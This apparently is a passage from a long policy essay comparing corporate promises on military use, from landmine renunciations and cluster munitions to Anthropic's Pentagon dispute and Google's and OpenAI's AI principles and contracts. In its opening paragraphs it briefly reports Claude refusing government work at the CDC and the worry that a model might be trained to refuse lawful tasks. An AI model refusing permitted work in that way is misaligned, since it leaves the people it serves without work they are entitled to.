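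Whether Claude might fail in the middle of a mission is partly a factual question, and the Pentagon retreated from its most alarming claim about it. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Undisputed evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. In the best-documented case of Claude refusing government work, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

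A narrower remaining worry is that a company with strong views about warfare might train a model that refuses to do something lawful, since training shapes how a model behaves in situations that nobody tested. Signing the "any lawful use" clause would not fix this, because it would not change what the model has learned. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that officials no longer trusted it, and its refusal to sign was at least weak evidence of how it might train later versions. That could justify choosing another supplier, but it is a poor reason to stop unrelated agencies from using Claude or to forbid military contractors from using it for non-military work.

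### The limits, the customer and the restricted uses

Anthropic kept both limits. It refused to drop them while it faced the full threat, a month before any court intervened, so this was a real test of the promise. It does not show that Anthropic will keep its other promises, since the company dropped its pledge to pause AI development under certain conditions.

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, at least while the designation under the 2018 act stands. Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and its contractors' commercial work, but *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) still listed the Washington case as ongoing in November. Even a complete victory there would only restore Anthropic's right to compete for Pentagon contracts, and Hegseth's instruction of January 9 would still require the clause Anthropic rejected.

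The restricted uses may have moved to other companies. The Pentagon now has seven other suppliers and a standing order to demand "any lawful use" from each of them, although OpenAI and Google negotiated their own wording. The public does not know whether the department has used any of their models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

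## What the promise costs: landmines and cluster munitions

Anthropic accepted a threatened loss of billions of dollars to keep two limits, but one company's decision can't show how much cost matters to companies in general. Showing that would require comparing many companies that faced the same request but had different amounts to lose. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) comes close to such a comparison by surveying American companies linked to antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The Pentagon was the main customer, and the companies could lawfully continue or refuse because the United States had not banned production.

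### Forty-seven companies and one request

Human Rights Watch identified 47 companies that had made antipersonnel mines, parts for them or systems for delivering them. It found many of the suppliers through invoices from a lawsuit over an assembly plant in Wisconsin. Starting in the summer of 1996, it wrote to the companies, asking them to renounce future involvement and warning that they would be named in a report and targeted in a "stigmatization" campaign. Seventeen companies renounced future involvement, 17 declined in writing, and 13 sent no written answer.

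The companies received the same request at about the same time, which is rare for corporate promises. But they also differed in size, products and ownership, so this was not an experiment. The table lists every company for which the survey or Human Rights Watch's *Appendix A* gives the value of Pentagon mine contracts, nearly all of them from 1985 to 1995.

| Response | Contract values, in millions of dollars | Total | Companies with no value given |
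|---|---|---|---|
| Renounced (17) | Olin Ordnance 86.2; Hughes Aircraft 58.6; Dyno Nobel 45.7; S W Electronics 0.4 | 191 | 13 |
| Declined (17) | Alliant Techsystems 336.5; Accudyne 150; Lockheed Martin 53.3; Nomura 21.5; Ensign-Bickford 15.1; Quantic 1.3; AAI 0.8; General Electric 0.7; Ferrulmatic 0.1 | 579 | 8 |
| No written answer (13) | Action Manufacturing 95.5; Intellitec 40.5; Mason & Hangar 8.5 | 145 | 10 |

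The figures are rough. Most combine antipersonnel and antitank mines, and they generally leave out income from subcontracting, which is how most of the small suppliers were paid.

Companies' past sales poorly predict whether they renounced. Of the eight companies in the table with contracts worth more than $40 million, three renounced (38 percent), compared with 14 of the other 39 (36 percent). In total, companies that declined had won three times as much in contracts as those that renounced, but the difference comes entirely from Alliant Techsystems, a Minnesota arms maker, and its subsidiaries Accudyne and Ferrulmatic. Without those three, the companies that declined had won about $93 million, less than half the renouncers' total.

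Future sales better explain which companies renounced mines. Hughes had designed and built one of the Army's mine systems, but that work ended in 1992. Olin got its mine business when it bought Aerojet Ordnance in 1994, two years after the last of Aerojet's listed contracts, and told Human Rights Watch that it had never sought to make antipersonnel mines. Both companies had already left the business when they renounced it. Alliant, by contrast, was the main contractor on the Pentagon's two most recent orders, which replaced mines used in the 1991 Gulf War and were completed only in late 1996. It had also lobbied against a ban on mine exports, claiming that the ban could cost American producers $500 million to $650 million in foreign sales.

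Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker with mine contracts as late as 1994, renounced for another reason. In August 1996 it told Human Rights Watch that "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances might lead it to supply mine components again. The Norwegian government, which had banned mine production at home, owned most of Dyno Nobel's parent company. Norwegian journalists asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get around the ban, and within days Dyno Nobel promised without reservation not to make mine components. Human Rights Watch's *Appendix B* lists Norwegian, German or Japanese parents for four of the 17 renouncers. Only six of the 47 companies were foreign-owned, so at least two-thirds of the foreign-owned companies renounced, compared with less than a third of the American-owned ones. Six is a small number, but several of the parents' home governments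 had already stopped mine production, and a subsidiary that refused to renounce would have embarrassed its owner.

### Companies with almost nothing to lose

Most of the companies that made the promise were electronics companies. The chips, diodes and capacitors in a mine are also used in pagers and refrigerators, and a company that sells millions of them loses very little by giving up one use. But some makers of similar parts declined. Vishay Intertechnology wrote that a promise would be "pointless" because it sold standard components, often through distributors, and in many cases did not know the final customer. Kemet, which made capacitors and did not sell them directly to the military, promised to do everything reasonably possible to avoid knowingly selling parts meant for mines. The two companies had much the same trouble tracing their parts, but Vishay also sold to the government and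 its contractors, so it may have had more to lose by offending them.

General Electric had annual sales of $79 billion, and its mine contracts came to $667,000 over four years. It still declined to renounce mine work, and it would not discuss its past involvement. Raytheon had already sold the transistor business that once supplied parts for mines, but said it did not generally make such formal renunciations. AAI, a defense contractor, wrote in August 1996 that it did not make mine systems and did not intend to. When Human Rights Watch congratulated it, AAI asked to be left off the list of companies that had renounced mine work.

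AAI was willing to stay out of the business but not to promise this publicly. Companies like these may have worried about offending the Pentagon, which bought many other things from them, or about encouraging campaigners to ask for more, but their letters don't show which. Either way, a public promise can cost a company more than the profit on the product, because a customer may treat the promise as criticism of its own conduct.

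For small suppliers, the customer that mattered was often another contractor. CAPCO, a Colorado company whose parts went to Accudyne, answered Human Rights Watch by repeating Alliant's four arguments for self-destructing mines word for word. Plastic Products, a Minnesota company, also made parts for Accudyne. Its president wrote that a sales engineer was telling Accudyne that the company would no longer mold parts for landmines and would return the tooling. Few of the other letters describe a company telling a customer to stop ordering.

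### A promise about orders nobody planned to place

Human Rights Watch found no American company that appeared to earn a significant share of its income from mines. It believed that no antipersonnel mines were in production after November 1996, and a Pentagon document showed no planned purchases through at least fiscal year 2004. M, the profit on the business at risk, was therefore close to zero for nearly every company.

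A hypothetical example shows how little the promise cost. Suppose a company could make $10 million on a new mine contract, with a one-in-five chance that orders will resume in eight years. If the company discounts future money by 10 percent a year, the chance at that contract is worth about $930,000 today. A company the size of Motorola or General Electric would hardly notice that sum, and could reasonably pay more to avoid a few months of bad publicity.

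The renunciations are therefore weak evidence that companies will give up profitable work on principle. They resemble the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, which states keep because the treaties require little of them. The refusals are more surprising, because 30 of the 47 companies would have given up almost nothing by making the promise and still would not make it, even under threat of a public campaign.

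Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* describes a second attempt in April 2000, by which point 19 companies had renounced antipersonnel mine production. The group wrote to 27 that had not, and only one, Quantic Industries, had changed its position. The Army had meanwhile bought 13,000 antitank mines for its Volcano system, which had previously come only with a mix of antitank and antipersonnel mines. Because the Army could redesign the system this way, it had little need to press companies that had renounced production.

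### How Motorola carried out its promise

Motorola was the first company to renounce involvement in antipersonnel mines. It did so after a film shot in Cambodia in 1995 showed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla unscrewing a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. Motorola investigated its export practices and began talking to Human Rights Watch and a veterans' group about what it could do. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told the company that its parts were also in two American mine systems, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to make sure it did not knowingly sell a part intended for use in an antipersonnel mine.

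The company then wrote a 40-page internal guideline and sent it to its plants in the United States and abroad. The guideline matters because the salesperson who decides whether to fill an order for chips can't follow a policy that exists only in a letter to an advocacy group. None of the other renouncers described anything comparable in their letters, although ASC Capacitors stopped making the capacitor that had gone into mines and said it would accept no new orders for it.

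The guideline is evidence that Motorola made an effort, but Human Rights Watch reported no orders that the company turned down because of it. The promise covers only sales that Motorola knows about, of parts intended for mines, and only as far as Motorola can reasonably prevent them. A chip that reached a mine factory through two distributors would not break it. Raytheon noticed these limits, writing that it understood "the basis of the Motorola statement and its flexibility". Without them, though, a maker of general-purpose chips could not honestly have promised anything, and Vishay gave the same difficulty as its reason for not making a promise.

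Several other companies copied Motorola's wording, and the president of TLSI, a New York electronics company, endorsed "the new Motorola policy". Motorola had shown that a large supplier could renounce landmine work without obvious harm to itself, which lowered the risk for smaller ones. An editorial in *Electronic Engineering Times* praised the decision but predicted that critics would accuse Motorola of appointing itself the judge of its customers' morals, much as the Pentagon's defenders later accused Anthropic.

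### Leaving cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. A 2008 international convention bans the weapons, but the United States never joined it.

Textron Systems was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. It ended production in 2016, after the US government stopped their sale to Saudi Arabia over civilian deaths in Yemen, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*. Orders had been falling, and some European investors refused to own shares in companies that made the weapons. Textron therefore gave up a product that it could no longer sell to a major customer and that was driving away shareholders. Ending production also did not commit the company to never resuming it.

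Northrop Grumman came closer to giving up existing business. When it bought the arms maker Orbital ATK, it inherited a Pentagon contract to test stored cluster munitions. Defense One's *Northrop Grumman Says It Will Walk Away From Cluster Bomb Contract* (2021) covers the January 2021 earnings call on which chief executive Kathy Warden announced that the company would withdraw from the contract. Northrop Grumman did not make cluster munitions, and Warden said the contract was meant to help remove them safely. She spoke of the need to be "thoughtful about potential human rights implications". Inside Defense, a trade publication, also quoted her as saying that even supporting work on cluster munitions was "of concern" for investors.

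Northrop Grumman gave up work the government was still paying for, though the income was probably very small by the company's standards. The humanitarian benefit is uncertain. Human Rights Watch described the work as testing the shelf life of the stockpile, which would help the military keep its weapons usable. If Warden's description is more accurate, investors' dislike of the association led the company to give up work that made old weapons less dangerous.

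Elbit Systems, an Israeli defense company, gave up far more than Textron did, because a very large customer was already considering its product. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), the US military began testing a new Israeli cluster shell, the M999, in 2017, and Elbit bought the shell's developer the next year. After investors in countries that had signed the convention objected, Elbit canceled the M999 and promised not to build any cluster weapons.

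Tomer, a state-owned arms company that the Israeli government had set up, had no such restriction and took over the work. The US Army adopted the shell under the name XM1208. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract for it without competitive bidding, more than Tomer's total sales of $173 million the year before. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a ceiling of $829.1 million over five years. Elbit's promise moved a large order to another supplier but did not stop the weapon.

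Elbit may not have lost all of that business. A 2024 Army publication lists it as a production partner for the XM1208. The Intercept asked Elbit and the Army about this, but neither had answered by the time it published. If the listing is accurate, Elbit has either broken its promise or narrowed it to shells it sells under its own name.

### What has tested these positions since

The first opportunity to return to mines came in 2004, when the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business* (2005) describes the weapons the Pentagon then planned. One was Spider, a network of munitions with tripwires. An operator would normally decide whether to fire, but a software setting could let the victim set off the munition instead, which the treaty forbids. The Pentagon budgeted $390 million to produce Spider and requested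 $1.3 billion for a second program, the Intelligent Munitions System.

None of the contractors that Human Rights Watch named for these programs had renounced landmines. Alliant, which had declined to do so in 1996, was developing Spider with Textron, which was not among the 47 companies. Day & Zimmermann, which had never answered the letter, and General Dynamics were subcontractors. *Landmine Abolitionists Balk at Pentagon's Pursuit of 'Alternatives'* (Komp, 2006) reports that Alliant and Textron received $31.1 million in July 2006 to produce Spider. The Pentagon had enough willing suppliers without the companies that had renounced landmines, and there is no sign that it asked any of those companies to reconsider.

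Takeovers complicate this record. In 1997 Raytheon, which had declined to renounce, bought the defense business of Hughes, a renouncer. In 1998 Vishay took control of Siliconix, another renouncer. In 2000, Human Rights Watch still listed both buyers as companies that had not renounced. Olin Ordnance, which had also renounced, became Primex Technologies, which General Dynamics bought in 2001. By 2005 General Dynamics was working on both of the new systems, although at other sites. This broke no promise, because Olin had spoken only for itself, and a buyer that did not adopt the promise could let it lapse.

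US policy then changed with each administration. President Trump loosened the limits on antipersonnel mines in 2020, and President Biden restored most of them in 2022, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. The same report lists no US production of these mines since 1997. On December 2, 2025, five weeks before his instruction on AI contracts, Secretary Hegseth removed the limits again. The Department of War's interim policy (2025) allows commanders to use mines anywhere in the world if the mines destroy themselves within 30 days, and lets the department buy more of them. Hegseth wanted a permanent policy within 90 days.

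The purchases that became public in 2025 and early 2026 were of other weapons.

| Weapon | Supplier | Contract value | Relation to earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XM1208 cluster shell | Tomer | $210 million, with a ceiling of $829 million | The shell that Elbit had canceled |
| XM204 anti-vehicle munition | Textron | $354 million, awarded in 2022 | Not a cluster munition of the kind Textron stopped making |
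| Volcano antitank canisters | Northrop Grumman | $18.9 million | Not covered by its 2021 withdrawal |

Janes, a defense publisher, describes the XM204 as an antitank mine that soldiers place by hand. The Army first issued it to troops in Europe on December 4, 2025 (Chambers, 2026, *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*). Textron has left cluster munitions and found a larger market in a related product. It has a further $162 million contract for a successor to the XM204 (Defense Daily, *Army Awards Textron $162 Million Deal To Develop Advanced Anti-Vehicle Precision Munition*).

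Northrop Grumman, whose contract the defense news site Army Recognition (2025) describes, bought Orbital ATK, the successor to Alliant, which refused Human Rights Watch in 1996. The same business is therefore still supplying Volcano mines, now without the antipersonnel ones, under an owner that has distanced itself from cluster munitions.

Of the five outcomes, "untested" still describes the promises about antipersonnel mines almost 30 years later. No company that renounced the mines is known to have returned to the business under its own name, but none is known to have turned down a Pentagon order either. The US government had more than ten million of the mines in storage in 2005, and with a stockpile that large it can go a long time without ordering more. It drew on antipersonnel mines again in late 2024, when the Biden administration announced that it would give some to Ukraine, according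 to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

Cluster munitions may bring a real test sooner. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) calls on the administration and Congress to halt all purchases and points out that American forces have not used the weapons since 2009. But the Army is planning for more. On November 20, 2025, it published a survey to find companies that could make up to 30,000 XM1208 shells a year and said that several manufacturers could share the work, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025). Tomer's contract already includes adapting the shell's technical documents for American use. If the Army goes ahead, Textron and Northrop Grumman will have to decide whether to stay out of a market that is growing again and whose customer buys much else from both of them.

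## How the promise is worded: Google and OpenAI on military use

Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to keep its chips out of landmines, and an outsider could hardly have proved that it had done less. The mine makers provide little evidence on whether such loose wording helps a promise last, because no customer is known to have pressured them to break one. Google and OpenAI provide better evidence, because both published rules against military uses of their AI and later took Pentagon work, and enough versions of the rules are public to show what changed.

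### Google's list of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, partly to help choose targets. Google worked on it until 2018. That year roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The work was worth only a few million dollars to Google, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and Palantir took it over. With so little money at stake and so many employees objecting, Google had good commercial reasons to leave.

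In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which it described as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They listed four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy. The wording of each left room for judgment, and only two are still recognizable in the text that replaced them in 2025.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Words that left room | Text since February 4, 2025 |
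|---|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause "overall harm" | Google could proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Google still weighs benefits against risks |
| Weapons and other technology for injuring people | "principal purpose or implementation"; "directly facilitate" | Gone |
| Surveillance | Only if "violating internationally accepted norms" | Gone |
| Technology that contravenes international law and human rights | "purpose"; "widely accepted principles" | Google aims to "stay consistent with" those principles |

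When Google published its principles, Fortune (2018) noted that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, and that Google had not specified the norms on surveillance at a time when the United States was rewriting many norms. Software that sorts drone footage might have passed the weapons test, since its purpose is to recognize objects. Google's practice in 2018 was nevertheless stricter than its text required, since a representative said that the company would probably not have joined Maven if the principles had existed earlier.

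The first sign that the list might cost Google money came in October 2018, when the company declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* reported that Google "couldn't be assured" the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract needed. The second reason makes the decision weaker evidence that Google would give up revenue to keep its promise, since it may not have been able to win the contract anyway.

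### What Google did while the list stood

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. An internal report obtained by The Intercept (2025) shows that Google knew before signing that it could not fully monitor how Israel would use the technology or prevent harmful uses. According to Deccan Herald, Google's consultants at Business for Social Responsibility had advised it to write its AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance.

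The signed contract reportedly did not reflect that advice, though the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes that it gave Google a right to suspend customers. Google's ordinary terms of service, which prohibit uses that lead to injury, death or the loss of rights, did not apply either. The Intercept (2024) found that Nimbus ran under an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government had drafted together. How this policy differs from the ordinary one is not public.

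Nimbus did not clearly break the 2018 list, which covered only weapons that Google itself would "design or deploy". A cloud service is a general tool, and under the principles Google was supposed to consider whether it was "providing general-purpose tools" or building something for one customer. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have taken the list to mean that Google's AI would not end up in weapons, but by 2021 it meant, at most, that Google would not build the weapons itself.

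In December 2022 Google also won a share of the $9 billion cloud contract that replaced JEDI. The list had not changed since 2018, when Google cited it as a reason not to bid on JEDI. Google may have since obtained the assurance it lacked then, or it may only have needed the certifications, but readers of the principles could not tell which.

### The deletion and Google's reasons

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. The change appeared near the end of a blog post about its annual report on responsible AI, under the heading "Updating AI Principles". Google's *Responsible AI* does not mention weapons or surveillance. Journalists still noticed the change because the new text dropped the old text's references to both.

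The post gives three reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. And there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". According to the post, democracies should lead, and companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

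Only the last of these reasons explains the deletion well. AI's general-purpose nature is a reason to clarify how a weapons rule applies to cloud services, but it has no bearing on purpose-built weapons. Google says it now bases its annual report on a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which is a method for managing risk and contains no list of forbidden uses. A company that wanted more national security work, however, would have found the old list awkward whenever it bid.

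No public evidence shows that a customer asked Google to delete the list, so the deletion is weaker evidence about customer pressure than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Google had also allowed for changes in an earlier version of the principles page, writing that "this list may evolve" without setting any conditions.

### Google's classified contract and its staff

Google's Gemini model powered the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform when it opened in December 2025. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

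This sentence names the same two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, but forbids neither. "Should not" expresses a preference, whereas a binding contract would use "shall not". Nothing defines "appropriate". The final phrase could also apply to both uses, and on that reading mass surveillance with a human overseer would satisfy even the preference. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes another clause, which denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The government can also have Google adjust its safety settings and filters.

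Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, concluded from these terms that the government can do whatever it wants with the model as long as it is lawful. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports his opinion and describes how little the staff could do. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter against the deal the day before Google confirmed it, and about a thousand had signed a week later. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, since the company cannot see what happens on networks cut off from the internet. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

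A quarter as many people signed as in 2018, but that is only part of the explanation. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract because management had never clearly announced it. In the model's terms, W, what Google loses when staff who object leave, had fallen, and so had d, the chance that people notice. P had also risen, since Google could point to what happened to Anthropic as the consequence of refusing.

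Google went against this trend on February 11, 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms, although it had advanced in the competition. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg reviewed records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. A year after deleting its promise about weapons, Google apparently still declined to build one. The rule behind that decision is internal, so Google could abandon it without the public knowing.

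### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and all "military and warfare" uses. This was far more exact than Google's list, because an outsider needed to know only whether the customer was an army, not what a weapon's principal purpose was. OpenAI then removed the phrase "military and warfare" but still told users not to "develop or use weapons" or harm others. It said the rewrite was meant to make its rules clearer. When reporters asked about the missing words, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned the cybersecurity tools it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create.

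In December 2024, after changing its policy, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, an arms company, to improve defenses against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes that included "warfighting" uses. The old policy would have ruled out both deals, but whether the new one did was open to argument, because a system that brings down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense but can also protect people from attack.

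OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work in February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and it named three "red lines" of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces several clauses of the contract, so readers can compare the red lines with the terms the department accepted.

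### The Pentagon clauses, phrase by phrase

The contract begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's red line on weapons is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract's clause bars the system from independently directing such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not apply where no rule requires human control. One of the authorities the clause cites, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's own policy and does not ban autonomous weapons.

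The first surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" as consistent with existing legal authorities. Critics objected that the government can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers and use AI to combine them. The clause might not prohibit this, because data that anyone can buy may not count as private, and monitoring under some internal procedure is not unconstrained. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

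On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data, which is a real gain because current law appears to permit that practice. The amendment is also broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, since it does not require the surveillance to be "mass". But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out surveillance that the department could describe as a by-product of something else. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

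Altman also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Neither of the two amendment clauses that OpenAI published contains this assurance. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract, as amended | Google's contract |
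|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data | "Should not" be used for it without oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction where the rules require human control | "Should not" be used for them without oversight |
| Does the limit depend on what is lawful? | No | On weapons, yes; on surveillance, arguably | Google has no veto over anything lawful |
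| If the law becomes looser | The limit stays | OpenAI says today's standards still apply | The government may do more |
| Control over the model in use | None after installation | OpenAI runs it in the cloud with its own filters | Google changes its filters on request |

None of OpenAI's published clauses specifies who decides what is lawful. In practice the department's lawyers decide first, because the department uses the model. OpenAI can then block a request with its filters, or end the contract if it believes the department has broken the terms. Anthropic's wording also needed interpreting, but a dispute about it would have depended on what the department was doing, and a legal opinion that the activity was permitted would not have settled it.

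OpenAI says later changes in the law will not loosen the limits, because its contract refers to the relevant "laws and policies as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. It also names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the titles, and Congress has amended both laws many times. "Applicable law" and "Department policy" carry no date and would normally mean whatever applies at the time. Unpublished clauses may settle the question. Even if OpenAI is right, the limits would be those of today's law, which Anthropic considered inadequate for AI surveillance.

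OpenAI's best argument is that it keeps control of the model. It runs the model on its own cloud systems, keeps what it calls "full discretion" over the safety filters, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. Anthropic had stricter contract wording but could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A filter that blocks a request works even if the contract is vague, as long as OpenAI is willing to use it against its customer. OpenAI adds that fully autonomous weapons need a model installed on the weapon itself, which a cloud service rules out. That argument covers the weapon itself but not necessarily the earlier steps, because a model in a data center could still select a target and pass it on. Google's clause at least mentions target selection.

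Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected weak safeguards from the start, because Secretary Hegseth was unlikely to give OpenAI what he had just refused Anthropic. The weapons clauses support that suspicion, but the amendment gave OpenAI a surveillance limit close to the one Anthropic had asked for, only days after Anthropic was punished. The department may have cared less about the practical limits than about the principle that its suppliers accept "all lawful purposes" and add their limits under that term. Or it may have considered "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" loose enough to accept.

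### Escape clauses

Google's remark that its list "may evolve" was an escape clause, wording that lets a company suspend or change its commitment. OpenAI wrote a much more careful one into its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for dangerous abilities and guards against them. The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" level, it requires them during development too.

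If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, an escape clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

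The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the danger that one more system adds to the existing danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.5 with reduced ones. Reducing the safeguards would therefore raise the total from 5.1 to 5.5 percent, an increase of about 8 percent, which some would call small. But OpenAI's own contribution would grow fivefold, which nobody would have thought acceptable without the rival. Whether the change "meaningfully" increases risk depends on which of these two increases is counted, and OpenAI decides that itself.

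A defender would say that a rigid promise is likely to break completely once a competitor ignores it, whereas this clause permits a limited, public retreat. The duty to announce the change is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from quietly narrowing its promise. Critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The last condition lets OpenAI lower its standards to just above its rival's, but no further. If other careful companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the lower limit for all of them.

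*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from outside the company, calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. If nobody can tell what "sufficiently minimize" requires, OpenAI can relax its safeguards below that standard without being noticed and without invoking the clause.

Only a competitor's conduct can trigger this clause; a customer's request cannot. This is a strength when the pressure comes from a government buyer. A large buyer could still trigger it indirectly by persuading one supplier to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, which would give OpenAI grounds to do the same.

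OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. In August 2026, it found that its coming model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No customer is publicly known to have asked it to go faster, so the episode shows that OpenAI was willing to delay training but gives little evidence of whether it would resist a buyer.

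OpenAI kept less closely to a softer sentence in the same document. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the text, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical under the existing version. OpenAI broke no commitment, because it had only said that it expected to make the update.

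The 2025 revision had also moved persuasion, the risk that models manipulate people's opinions, out of the framework and into other policies. A year later, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. OpenAI still calls its approach to that risk exploratory, but it can no longer drop the subject from its safety documents just by revising a voluntary policy.

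### Does exact wording help a promise last?

Google's and OpenAI's promises, compared with Anthropic's limits, do not show a simple relation between how specific a promise is and whether it survives pressure. Under the model of a firm's decision, specificity should help because it raises d.

| Text | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses | Exact | Dropped, January 2024 |
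| Google's limits on weapons and surveillance | Named uses with qualifiers | Narrowed while in force, then dropped, February 2025 |
| Google's clauses on overall harm and international law | Hardly testable | Still there in softer form; untested |
| OpenAI's ban on developing or using weapons | Named use, undefined | Narrowed for the Pentagon |
| OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons | Exact in the announcement, conditional in the contract | Narrowed |
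| OpenAI's red line on surveillance | Loose at first, more exact after the amendment | Narrowed, then partly restored; the new wording is untested |
| OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards | Exact conditions, vague standard | Untested |
| Anthropic's two limits | Named uses, few definitions | Kept |

Google's contract of 2026 is missing from the table because its sentence on surveillance and weapons commits nobody to anything.

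The most specific wording went first. Google removed the two items on its list that named a use and kept the two that required only good judgment. Counting the promises still on company websites would therefore make vague ones look the most durable, but they last mainly because no customer needs them removed.

The model can account for this with one more quantity. Let R be the cost of openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it. A company under pressure will choose the cheaper of withdrawal and breach, so it keeps its word only if

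K < min(d(A + W + L), R) + V

In the first case from the earlier table, refusing the contract costs K = 32, a visible breach costs 45 and the leaders attach no value to the principle. If the promise is worded exactly, the company keeps it as long as R, the cost of withdrawing it, is above 32. If R is only 20, the company deletes the promise and takes the contract. If the wording is vague, a quiet breach costs 15, so the company leaves the text alone and reinterprets it. Exact wording therefore protects the promise only if R is also high; otherwise the company deletes the promise instead of reinterpreting it.

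R seems to have been low for both companies. Deleting a promise does no immediate harm, and people who would protest against a particular weapon may not protest against a revised web page. Neither company restored the words it had removed.

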